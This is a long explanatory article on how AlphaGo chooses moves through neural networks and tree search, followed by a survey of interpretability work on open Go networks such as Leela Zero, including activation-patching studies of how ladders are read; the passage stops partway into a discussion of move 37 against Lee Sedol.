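# How AlphaGo reasons without language, and what that means for interpreting trained systems

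## How does AlphaGo choose a move?

AlphaGo is a program that DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, developed to play the board game Go. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first win by a program over a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recalls that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and that specialists thought no program would beat the top players for at least another ten.

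AlphaGo chooses its moves without using words at any stage. It combines a search with a set of neural networks. The search tries out possible continuations and keeps statistics on them. The networks take a board position and produce a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. After a game, there is a record of the search's counts and averages, plus the millions of numbers inside the networks. How much of this a person can understand depends on what each number represents.

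### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first. Stones never move, but they can be captured and removed. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Under the Chinese rules used in AlphaGo's matches, a player then scores one point for each intersection their stones occupy and each empty intersection they surround, called territory. White gets an extra 7.5 points, the *komi*, for moving second, and the half point rules out a draw.

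Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the chain's liberties are the empty points directly next to it. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, they capture the whole chain and remove it from the board. A chain with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent can capture it with their next move. Another rule forbids repeating an earlier position. It matters mostly in a *ko*, a shape in which the two players could otherwise keep capturing single stones from each other forever.

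Whether a group of stones survives usually depends on its eyes, which are empty points the group encloses. Suppose Black has surrounded a white group with one eye. Black can fill every outside liberty, then play in the eye and capture the group. If the group has two separate eyes, Black can't capture it, because a black stone in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye still gives White a liberty. Black would need to fill both eyes in one turn, so the group is permanently alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is dead, even while its stones are still on the board, and strong players seldom bother to play out the capture. The board doesn't show which groups are alive or dead, so players have to work it out, and much of the skill in Go lies in doing so.

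In a ladder, the attacker tries to capture a chain of stones by chasing it in a diagonal zigzag across the board. The attacker puts the chain in atari, the defender extends to gain a second liberty, and the attacker takes one of the two away again. If the chase reaches the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the entire chain. If one of the defender's own stones lies in the path, the chain connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker's position badly weakened. A single stone in one corner can therefore decide a fight in the opposite corner. Ladders are a useful test of what a program has worked out because a ladder either works or fails, and a person can check which by reading a long but simple sequence of moves.

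### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input, here a description of the board, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own multipliers, adds up the products and a constant, and sends the total to the next layer, or sends zero if the total is negative. The multipliers and constants are the adjustable numbers, called weights. If negative totals weren't replaced with zero, all the layers together would compute only a weighted sum, and adding more layers wouldn't help.

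Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which direction to change each weight to shrink the error, and moves each weight a tiny step that way. After millions of repetitions the errors are small, and the weights then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers that the units compute for one input, so adding a stone to the board changes the activations but not the weights. The weights hold what the network has learned about Go in general, and the network uses them to compute the activations, which hold whatever it works out about the current position.

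AlphaGo's networks are convolutional, so each layer applies the same small filters of weights at every point of the board. A capture works the same way in the top left as in the bottom right, so the network needs to learn the pattern only once. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui. Its move-choosing network takes as input a stack of 48 board-sized grids. They mark the stones, how long ago each point was played, the liberties of each chain, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a move would start a working ladder or escape from one, so people supplied some elementary Go knowledge by hand. The input passes through twelve layers of 192 filters, each covering a patch of 3×3 points (5×5 in the first layer), and a last layer turns the result into one probability per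 point. These dimensions give about 3.9 million weights and, for every position, about 830,000 activations in the hidden layers. The layout of those activations matters a good deal to anyone trying to interpret them.

### Learning from people, then from self-play

A policy network gives each legal move a probability. To train AlphaGo's, DeepMind collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on the KGS Go Server, a website for online play. It set the first million aside for testing and trained the network on the other 28.4 million. At each position, training nudged the weights so as to make the human's actual move more probable:

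$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a|s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

Here $s$ is the position, $a$ the move the human played, $\sigma$ the network's weights, and $p_\sigma(a|s)$ the probability the network assigns to $a$. The most accurate version predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time in games it had not trained on, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. That version averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which made it too slow to be useful in a search. The network in the match program scored 55.4%.

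Predicting people and winning games are different goals, so a further stage of training aimed at winning. DeepMind copied the human-trained network and let the copy play games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The update has almost the same form as before:

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t|s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made move $a_t$ won the game and −1 if that player lost, and $\rho$ stands for the weights of the copy. Training makes every move by the winner slightly more probable and every move by the loser slightly less, including good moves in lost games. This is a very crude way to assign credit, but it works because the noise averages out over about 1.3 million games. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one.

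AlphaGo's network improved by self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, without doing any search. It drew each move from its own probabilities, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. The 11% win rate often quoted beside this result belongs to the previous state of the art, an older network trained on human games. AlphaGo's own human-trained network won 55% against Pachi, also without search, in a separate tournament where Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move. Because the settings differ, the rise from 55% to 85% is only a loose measure of what self-play added. The self-play network's win rate of over 80% against the human-trained network is a cleaner measure.

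The value network answers a different question: who is going to win? It takes a position and returns one number between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and +1, a certain win. A value $v$ corresponds to a winning chance of $(1+v)/2$, so 0.50 means 75%. Ideally the number would give the result under perfect play, but nobody knows perfect play. Silver and colleagues settled for the average result when the improved policy network plays both sides:

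$$v^{p}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,z_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_{t \ldots T} \sim p\,]$$

This is the expected outcome $z$ from position $s$ if both players follow policy $p$ until the end of the game.

The team first trained the value network on positions from the human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, and the network memorised games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the policy network play over 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, close enough to show that what the network had learned applied to new games. A single pass through the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

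AlphaGo also has a fast rollout policy, which uses a weighted sum over small local patterns instead of a deep network. It correctly predicts the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. That speed makes rollouts practical. In a rollout, the fast policy plays both sides to the end of the game, and the program checks who won.

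### The search

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. That gives roughly $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, possible sequences, far too many for any computer to search. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, a selective method from 2006 that Pachi and the other strong Go programs already used. AlphaGo's networks make the search even more selective. The policy network narrows the moves to consider, and the value network evaluates positions, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

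The current position is the root of a tree, and every move is a branch to a new position. For each move $a$ from each position $s$ in the tree, the program stores three quantities:

- $P(s,a)$, the prior: the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search.
- $N(s,a)$, the visit count: how many times the search has gone down this branch.
- $Q(s,a)$, the average value of the evaluations that the search has collected beyond this branch.

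The tree grows through simulations, thousands of them for each move on the board. A simulation starts at the root and walks down, at each position taking the move with the highest score:

$$Q + c \times P \times \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{N + 1}$$

Here $Q$, $P$ and $N$ are the three stored quantities for the move, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of visits so far to all the moves from the same position. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores; against Fan Hui it was 5. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has visited little so far. Each visit to a move raises the denominator by one, while the square root in the numerator grows slowly, so the bonus for a much-visited move shrinks and the choice depends mainly on the move's average result.

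Sooner or later the walk arrives at a position that the tree does not contain yet, a leaf. AlphaGo evaluates the leaf in two ways. The value network gives its estimate $v_\theta(s_L)$, and a rollout from the leaf gives a result $z_L$ of +1 or −1. A mixing weight $\lambda$ combines them:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda z_L$$

The match program set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives the value network's estimate and the rollout result equal weight. Once more than about 40 simulations have passed through a branch, the search adds the position at its end to the tree, and the policy network assigns prior probabilities to the moves from there.

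The program then updates every move on the path from the leaf back to the root, adding one visit and working the new evaluation into the move's average. If a move had three visits averaging 0.20 and the new evaluation is 0.60, the average becomes (3 × 0.20 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.30. The sign of the evaluation flips at every level, since what is good for Black is equally bad for White. An evaluation twenty moves deep therefore shifts the numbers at the root a little, and the program uses these numbers to guide the next simulation. If White has a strong answer to some black move, more and more simulations find that answer, and the average for the black move falls. The search finds refutations through this averaging, although nobody programmed the idea of a refutation into it.

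When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. That move usually also has the best average, but visit counts are less sensitive to outliers, since a high average over a few visits may be a fluke. If the most-visited move doesn't have the best average, the match version searches for longer.

The match program took its priors from the human-trained policy network. The version improved by self-play was the stronger player, but the human-trained network did better in the search. Silver and colleagues suspect that this is because people spread their choices over several promising moves, while training to win concentrates on the single best one. A prior in the 2016 program is therefore a forecast of what a strong amateur would play, not a measure of how good the move is.

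DeepMind also measured what each part contributes by removing parts and running a tournament. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo (single machine, 5 seconds per move) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete: policy network, value network, rollouts, search | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
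| Without the policy network (simple pattern-based priors instead) | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

The full program is rated almost 1,400 Elo points above the policy network alone, a far larger gap than the one between a decent club player and a strong one. The rollouts are crude, but they add more strength than the value network, and the two together do much better than either alone, presumably because they make different mistakes. An account of why AlphaGo played a move therefore has to cover the search as well as the networks, since even a perfect explanation of the policy network would only explain a much weaker player.

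### A worked example

In this example, a position has had 10,000 visits, the square root of which is 100, and $c = 5$. Move A is a familiar kind of move, with a prior of 0.4, 9,000 visits and an average value of 0.50. The policy network gives move B a prior of only 0.0001, and the search has never tried it. Move B therefore has no average value yet, so the example assumes that it starts at 0.50, the same as A.

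- Move A: 0.50 + 5 × 0.4 × 100 / 9,001 = 0.50 + 0.022 = 0.522
- Move B: 0.50 + 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.50 + 0.050 = 0.550

B has the higher score, so the search examines it before A, even though B's prior is 4,000 times smaller. If the evaluation is 0.30, B's score is 0.325, because its bonus has halved with the first visit, and the search returns to A. If A's average doesn't change, the search won't try B again until the position has had roughly 650,000 visits. If the evaluation is 0.70 instead, B's score is 0.725, and the search keeps choosing B for as long as its average stays high. If it stays high long enough, B overtakes A in visits and AlphaGo plays it. AlphaGo can therefore play a move to which its policy network gave a very low probability, as it did with move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol, which DeepMind gave odds of about one in ten thousand.

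The result depends on the assumption about B's starting value. The *Nature* paper sets the counts and totals of a new move to zero, which leaves its average undefined. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) sets the starting value to 0, an even chance of winning, for the successor program AlphaGo Zero. This is a heavy penalty when the player is well ahead. B would score 0.05 and go untried for about a million visits. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a milder rule, used in the open-source program KataGo. An untried move starts from the value of the position it branches from, minus a deduction of up to 0.2 that grows as the search covers more of the prior. With these numbers, B would start between 0.30 and 0.37, and the search would still choose A. KataGo drops the deduction only at the root of the tree in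 training games, where its rule matches the example's assumption exactly.

How readily a search looks at unlikely moves therefore depends partly on small engineering choices, which differ between programs. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo add random noise to the priors at the root. The noise makes up a quarter of each prior, so a move that looks hopeless occasionally gets a prior large enough for the search to visit it.

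### Successors and stand-ins

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was close to the one in the *Nature* paper, but its networks were larger and its value network had trained on games played by the full program, including search. AlphaGo Zero differed more, starting from random play and learning without any human games. Its input is just the stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it is, without the hand-made grids for liberties and ladders. A single network produces both the move probabilities and the value, through separate outputs that branch from a shared trunk of layers. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts, so it evaluates each leaf with the value output alone.

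Training became a loop around the search. The program plays itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. The network then learns to predict two things from each position, namely how the search spread its visits over the moves and who won the game. The search nearly always picks better moves than the bare network, so copying the search improves the network, and a better network makes the next round of searches better again. One formula covers it:

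$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Training reduces the loss $l$. Its first term is the squared difference between the predicted value $v$ and the actual result $z$. The middle term shrinks as the move probabilities $p$ get closer to the search's probabilities $\pi$. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ from growing large (its $c$ is unrelated to the constant in the search formula).

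After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement for a general audience, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the new training algorithm above all. Results in the research paper suggest that the architecture was important too. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same games, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600.

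In the same paper, a network with AlphaGo Zero's design that was trained on human games predicted human moves better than the self-taught network but lost to it, which suggests that self-play leads to a somewhat different way of playing. Without search, the final AlphaGo Zero network reached a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the 2016 AlphaGo, which used full search on 176 graphics processors. The newer network produces from its weights, in one pass, much of what the older program had to find by searching, so there is no search record of that skill. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so search still added a great deal of strength.

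*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game and nearly identical settings. AlphaZero differs from AlphaGo Zero in small ways. It predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess has draws, and it doesn't use rotations and reflections, because these change the game in chess but not in Go. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, though it examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

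DeepMind published these methods but never released AlphaGo's weights. Outsiders can study its games and the statistics DeepMind published, but they cannot feed the networks a position and look at the activations. Researchers who study the inside of such programs therefore use AlphaZero when DeepMind staff take part, and open copies otherwise. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists several programs that follow AlphaGo Zero's approach, including Leela Zero and KataGo. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero within days of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and volunteers supplied the computing power to train it. It replicates AlphaGo Zero almost exactly, including the size of its largest networks. Leela Chess Zero, an open copy of AlphaZero for chess, grew out of the same code in 2018. KataGo reached superhuman strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors,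 and its developer, David Wu, put the trained networks online along with the code.

The copies are limited evidence about the 2016 AlphaGo. All of them are based on AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero and learned from self-play, whereas AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games. If Leela Zero can detect whether a ladder works, it had to learn this from input that shows only the stones, but AlphaGo received the answer as part of its input. KataGo's input also includes hand-made features such as ladders, and it is explicitly trained to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. It is therefore not very surprising to find a map of territory inside KataGo. Leela Zero was never trained to produce such a map, so finding one there would reveal more about what a network learns from self-play without explicit training.

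## In what form does a Go network hold what it knows?

People who call a Go network non-linguistic may mean that no words go in or come out, that its activations aren't built the way sentences are, or that training rewards results and so never pushes the network towards human vocabulary. Not all of these claims are certain.

### What "non-linguistic" can mean

We know that no words go into or come out of these programs, because people designed them that way. Leela Zero, the open replica of AlphaGo Zero, takes in grids of zeros and ones and outputs 362 numbers for the moves, one for each point and one for passing, plus a single number for the value of the position. It produces no text in between either, whereas many language models write out a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in words) before they answer.

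Whether the activations are built like sentences is harder to say. It isn't enough to point out that they are numbers, since a computer also stores a novel as numbers. Sentences consist of parts that keep their meaning when someone rearranges them. "Black surrounds White" and "White surrounds Black" use the same three words, and anyone who understands one understands the other. A network could do something similar by holding one list of numbers for each place on the board and another for each colour, and combining the two to represent a stone. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes such a layout in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that predicts moves in a different board game:

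$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{c(s)}^{\top}$$

Here $r_s$ is the list of numbers for square $s$, and $f_{c(s)}$ is the list for whatever occupies it. Replacing one term of the sum changes one square and leaves the others unchanged. This is far from a language, but it has reusable parts in fixed roles. Claiming that a Go network has no such parts requires evidence from that network.

The claim about training is certainly true of AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero, because no term in their loss refers to eyes or territory. It is only partly true of the 2016 AlphaGo. Its policy network learned to copy human moves, and Plaat notes that its hand-made input marked moves that would fill one of the player's own eyes.

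A network trained on results may still learn human concepts, because it faces the same captures and ladders as a human player. There is some reason, though, to expect it to make finer distinctions than words can express. Hand-written evaluation formulas worked in chess but failed in Go because influence, territory and the safety of groups depend so much on context, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Go players had words for these concepts, but nobody managed to turn them into a formula that produced strong play.

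Self-play training does pass on the search's preferences to the network. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) shows this in small four-block Go networks, each trained on about 1,300 games. Some of them learned from a search with an added preference for moves that capture or rescue stones. These networks then proposed such moves themselves, and the search only had to confirm them. A network trained without the preference gave the same moves a probability of only about 0.003. All these networks were very weak players, so the results are weak evidence about strong programs. Still, training turned a preference that a programmer can state in one line into weights that make such moves more probable, and the line itself appears nowhere in the network.

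### How Leela Zero lays out a position

*Explaining AlphaGo* (2019), an early attempt at interpretation, mapped where the surrounding stones affected the evaluation made by the value network of ELF OpenGo, another replica of AlphaGo Zero. These maps show which regions matter but not what the network computes about them. Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) went much further with Leela Zero. It is an informal forum post about work from an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Du studied the network without search, and chose Leela Zero over KataGo because KataGo receives ladder information as input, which would have left little to explain.

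Leela Zero has 18 input grids. Eight mark the stones of the player to move in the last eight positions, eight mark the opponent's stones, and two show whose turn it is. AlphaGo Zero has 17 because it uses a single grid for the turn, all ones for Black and all zeros for White. The filters treat points beyond the edge of the board as zeros, so this grid shows where the board ends only when Black is to move. This gave Black a slight advantage, which Leela Zero's extra grid removes.

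The network receives the stones as "mine" and "theirs" rather than as black and white. In Leela Zero, people chose this encoding. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), networks that receive only a transcript of the moves and must infer the board often learn the same distinction.

The largest Leela Zero network has 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and 47 million weights. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to the numbers it received, instead of replacing them:

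$$x_{l+1} = \max(0,\; x_l + f_l(x_l))$$

Here $x_l$ is the input to block $l$, and $f_l$ is the correction the block computes with two layers of 3×3 filters. The maximum sets negative totals to zero. Each block outputs the position as 256 grids of 19×19 numbers, which makes 92,416 activations per block and about 3.7 million in all.

To see what the intermediate numbers contain, Du fed the activations after each block into the policy output, skipping all later blocks. Researchers call this technique the logit lens when they use it on language models. The shape of the position is recognisable even after the first block, although training connected the policy output only to the last block and the result could easily have been noise. In Du's two example positions, the brightest points after block 10 are already roughly the moves that the complete network favours. The picture is still noisy, however,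 and doesn't come close to the final probabilities until after block 30.

Du also measured the distance between the early and final probabilities on 50 random positions from real games. A later study of a chess network, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), describes this use of the logit lens as "limited to divergence metrics". The criticism is fair, since a distance doesn't show what kind of mistakes the early guesses contain.

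The test works because all the blocks use roughly the same layout. Information about a point on the board mostly stays at that point's place in the grids, and a channel mostly keeps its role from one block to the next, although some channels are cleared partway through and take on a new role. A researcher who identifies a channel near the end can therefore trace it back through earlier blocks. Some channels hold each player's stones throughout the network. Channel 166 holds something close to a map of the best moves, and it is already active only on empty points after the first block.

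This probably applies to AlphaGo Zero, whose design Leela Zero copies, but it may not apply to the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. That program's networks had no residual blocks, so each layer replaced the previous layer's numbers, and nothing in the design made a channel likely to represent the same thing from one layer to the next.

### Passing on the top edge, value in a checkerboard

Passing is the only move without a place on the board, so the network has to store information about it somewhere else. Du found where by reading the weights of the policy output. This output first combines the 256 channels into two grids, both of which look like maps of good moves. One grid is shifted down by a row, which leaves its top row free. The network uses that row to hold most of its information about how good passing would be. An edge makes some sense for this, because stones are less common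 there than elsewhere. Play is even less common in the corners, and Du has no explanation for why the network doesn't use them.

Oddly, the weights also make numbers in the third row from the bottom of the unshifted grid add more to the pass output than numbers elsewhere. A position whose best moves lie in that row should therefore raise the probability of passing, for reasons unrelated to Go. Du made up such a position and gave the network four versions of it, equivalent under the symmetries of the game. The move probabilities were essentially the same in all four, but the probability of passing was two to three times as high in the predicted orientation as in the others. The position was artificial, but the prediction could have failed, and people would have been unlikely to find the effect by playing against the program.

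The value output also combines the 256 channels, into a single grid, and then computes 256 further numbers from that grid. Only 55 of these numbers have any real influence on the value; 6 raise it and 49 lower it. Each of the 55 depends on the grid in a checkerboard pattern, and the patterns that raise the value are offset by one column from those that lower it. Nothing in Go distinguishes alternate points like this. Image networks are known for checkerboard patterns, which researchers trace to filters that skip points or to layers that merge neighbouring ones. Leela Zero has neither, and the cause of its checkerboards is unknown.

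Whether it is time to pass and who is ahead are both familiar questions to any Go player. But the network stores the answers in unfamiliar places, and anyone who read the grids as pictures of the board would misread them.

### Testing what an activation does

Finding a channel that matches a human idea doesn't prove that the network uses it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) distinguishes correlational evidence, where an internal quantity rises and falls with a property of the input, from causal evidence, where changing the quantity changes the output as predicted. Pictures of channels give correlational evidence, as do probes, which are small models trained to predict a concept from the activations.

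Activation patching gives causal evidence about which activations affect a network's output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as whether a Go board has a certain stone, and saves the activations. The researcher then reruns the first input, but replaces a chosen group of activations with those from the second and lets the network compute the rest as usual. If the output moves towards the output for the second input, the replaced activations carry information about the stone that the network uses. If the output stays the same, those activations don't matter for this behaviour, even if they seem to represent the stone.

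Overwriting activations can also change the output by damaging the calculation, so patching needs controls. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used such a control on a language model that plays a board game. The experiment took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and patched a late layer with activations from the other board in the pair. The model then chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the patch. Activations from an unrelated board changed the model's choice in only 12 cases, so the effect came from information about the paired board rather than from the disruption.

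### The ladder experiment

Du applied patching to ladders, with help from Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman. A ladder breaker is a defender's stone that lies in the ladder's path and makes it fail. The team made 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair show the start of a ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but only one has a breaker. The pairs vary in where the ladder starts and where the breaker is, but they use only two starting lengths, because the network judges shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Du suspects this is because players hardly ever play long ladders out, so the training games contain few of them.

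The policy network distinguishes ladders with a breaker from ladders without one. Without a breaker, it gives the move that continues the ladder an average log probability of −0.925, which corresponds to 39.7%. With a breaker, the average is −3.375, or 3.4%.

The team then ran the boards without a breaker while patching in activations from the boards with one, and measured how much of the difference each patch reproduced:

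$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network responds as though the breaker were there. Even an effect of 100% wouldn't prove that nothing else matters, because some parts of the network may have negative effects, and the positive ones can then add up to more than 100%. Some late blocks do have the opposite effect and make the network less confident in a ladder that works.

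Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks (0 to 4) has an effect of 79.9%. On the average figures, the probability of the ladder move falls from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The patch overwrites 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, or about one in every 2,000 activations. Patching the next most important channel, 244, in the same blocks has an effect of 15.7%. This comparison also serves as a control, since an equally large patch to other channels has far less effect.

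The signal appears about as early as it can. Each block has two layers of 3×3 filters, so information travels at most two points per block in any direction. On one of the example boards, the breaker is far enough away that it needs at least four blocks to affect the activations at the ladder move, and channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards by block 4. A breaker on the far side of the board could only affect those activations in a later block.

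Channel 118 seems to register a stone on a certain diagonal path, whether or not there is a ladder for it to break. When Du moved one black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy changed completely but channel 118 stayed almost the same. "Ladder channel" would therefore be the wrong name, and people have no everyday word for "a stone that would break a ladder here, if there were a ladder". Later blocks must combine this information with evidence that a ladder has started, but Du didn't trace how the network recognises one.

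The analysis covers only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. A ladder can run in four directions. A human player understands all four with one concept, but a convolutional network has no built-in knowledge of rotation, and Leela Zero learned a separate mechanism for each. Bashkansky and Hayman's work suggests that the mechanisms for the other three directions also have an early breaker signal with a large effect.

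It is much less clear how the signal in channel 118 forms. The team identified 154 components that contribute to it, where a component is one channel in one block: 41 in block 0, 58 in block 1, 37 in block 2 and 18 in block 3. Together they reproduce an effect of only 31.5%, about two fifths of what the patch on channel 118 achieves. For a complete account, the team would have to choose among 40 × 256 = 10,240 such components. In the largest comparable diagram at the time, for a small language model, the components were chosen from 156. Du decided that a full diagram for the ladder would take too much computing and wouldn't mean much to a reader. So the judgement passes through a channel that a person can find and label, but the calculation before and after it is spread over much of the network.

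Du wanted to know whether the network performs a search of its own. Patching showed that some channels that looked as if they were playing the ladder out across the board had no causal role in the decision, which illustrates why pictures of activations aren't enough to explain a decision. Since the judgement forms within five blocks, Du concludes that Leela Zero reads these ladders with simple heuristics.

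### Ladder knowledge in other networks

In a forum thread, *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a player called moha suggested that a network could judge a ladder without reading it out, by checking whether the nearest stone along one diagonal is white, and closer than the nearest black stone along the neighbouring diagonal. Earlier in the thread, John Fairbairn had written that people don't read most ladders out either, but check a band six points wide along the path. Another strong player answered that he had never used this rule, so humans may not all represent ladders in the same way.

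The ability also seems to depend on network size. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the Go player xela gave seven Leela Zero networks a position in which White should start a ladder, and recorded the probability each network's policy assigned to the right move before any search.

| Leela Zero network | Residual blocks | Probability of the correct ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% |
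| 91 | 6 | 53% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% |

A high number here could just reflect a bias towards ladders, so xela also tried a position in which the ladder fails. The networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks got it wrong even with 2,000 simulations, reading only a few steps of the ladder. The 40-block network got it right without reading the ladder at all. Another forum member objected that this network might have memorised a link between that corner and that ladder, and suggested moving the ladder breaker one point at a time. Du's boards vary the breaker's position, which makes memorisation less likely.

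Even a large network can get a ladder wrong. A third player tested a slightly later Leela Zero network on a position in which Black had just broken the ladder with a move across the board. The program chose a reply that didn't repair the ladder, and it searched Black's escape in only three of its 1.3 million simulations.

All these Leela Zero networks learned by self-play. Networks trained on human games, like AlphaGo's policy network, seem to handle ladders less well. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a plain ten-block residual network on a million games by strong amateurs, then trained a small output on its fixed activations to recognise ladders. Its accuracy was 59.15%, rising to 80.01% when the network also contained transformer blocks, which let every point draw directly on every other point.

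David Wu, KataGo's developer, had run into the same difficulty in his early experiments. A network trained specifically to spot ladders could do so with three or four blocks, as long as the ladder was within reach of its filters. Networks trained to predict expert moves didn't learn to spot them. Wu suspected that good players seldom start a ladder that fails, so the games contain few examples to learn from. AlphaGo's designers gave the network the answer in two input grids, and if Wu is right, it probably would not have learned this from the human games alone.

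### Territory in a network trained only on moves

A network trained on human games can learn things it was not trained to predict. In a comment on Du's report, Wu describes an earlier network that he had trained only to predict a human player's next move. It never received a game's result or score, yet one of its internal grids developed into something a Go player would recognise as a rough map of territory.

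Wu found the map in a part of the network that summarises the whole board. Sixteen channels feed into that part, and he could roughly label most of them. One was active in regions that the player controlled and another in regions that the opponent controlled. Others responded to unsettled borders or weak groups, and one was active wherever there was a ko worth fighting over. After an important ko capture, the network's suggested moves also began to include distant threats, which they otherwise never did. Wu could not explain five channels that reacted to the most recent moves.

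This finding comes closest to the 2016 AlphaGo, whose policy network also learned only to predict human moves. If territory helps predict what people play, AlphaGo's network could well have held a similar map. But Wu's network had a different architecture, including the whole-board summary that AlphaGo's lacked. He also identified the territory channels by eye and reports no patching test, so the evidence for them is weaker than for channel 118.

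Du didn't examine whether Leela Zero computes territory. Wu thinks it almost certainly computes something close to territory, perhaps adjusted for how certain each area is. He expects that it also computes something close to liberties. Experts care less about the literal liberty count than about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group, which can depend on which other group is in the fight, or on a ko. A network that tracks these more useful quantities will look imprecise when tested for the textbook ones.

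### Go networks since 2023

Researchers have since turned to chess for detailed tracing. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split Leela Chess Zero's computation into parts, only a few of which are active at a time, and tested them with causal interventions. No published work seems to do the same for a Go network. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) describe ideas behind Go moves in words, but they state that their method doesn't measure whether the words match the engine's internal reasoning.

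*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) connected KataGo to a language model without trying to interpret KataGo's activations. A small network converted the activations, 384 channels at each of the 361 points, into input for the language model. The combined system was trained on only 8,000 positions to predict the moves of human players at two levels, a middling amateur and a strong one. It predicted 48% and 50% of the moves, about 10 percentage points more than a version that received KataGo's output as text. KataGo's activations therefore hold information about human play that the text left out. However, the text listed only KataGo's top moves with their probabilities and values, and a fuller description in words might have closed some of the gap.

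## How much does the search record explain?

The search is the easiest part of AlphaGo to read because every number it stores belongs to a particular move in a particular position. A channel in a network has no label until a researcher works out what it does. The best-known test of what the search record can explain is move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in that game. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit. The usual shoulder hit goes on the fourth line, against a stone on the third, and gives the opponent territory along the edge and the attacker a wall facing the centre. A shoulder hit one line further out gives the opponent much more territory, and professionals generally thought that was too much to give up.

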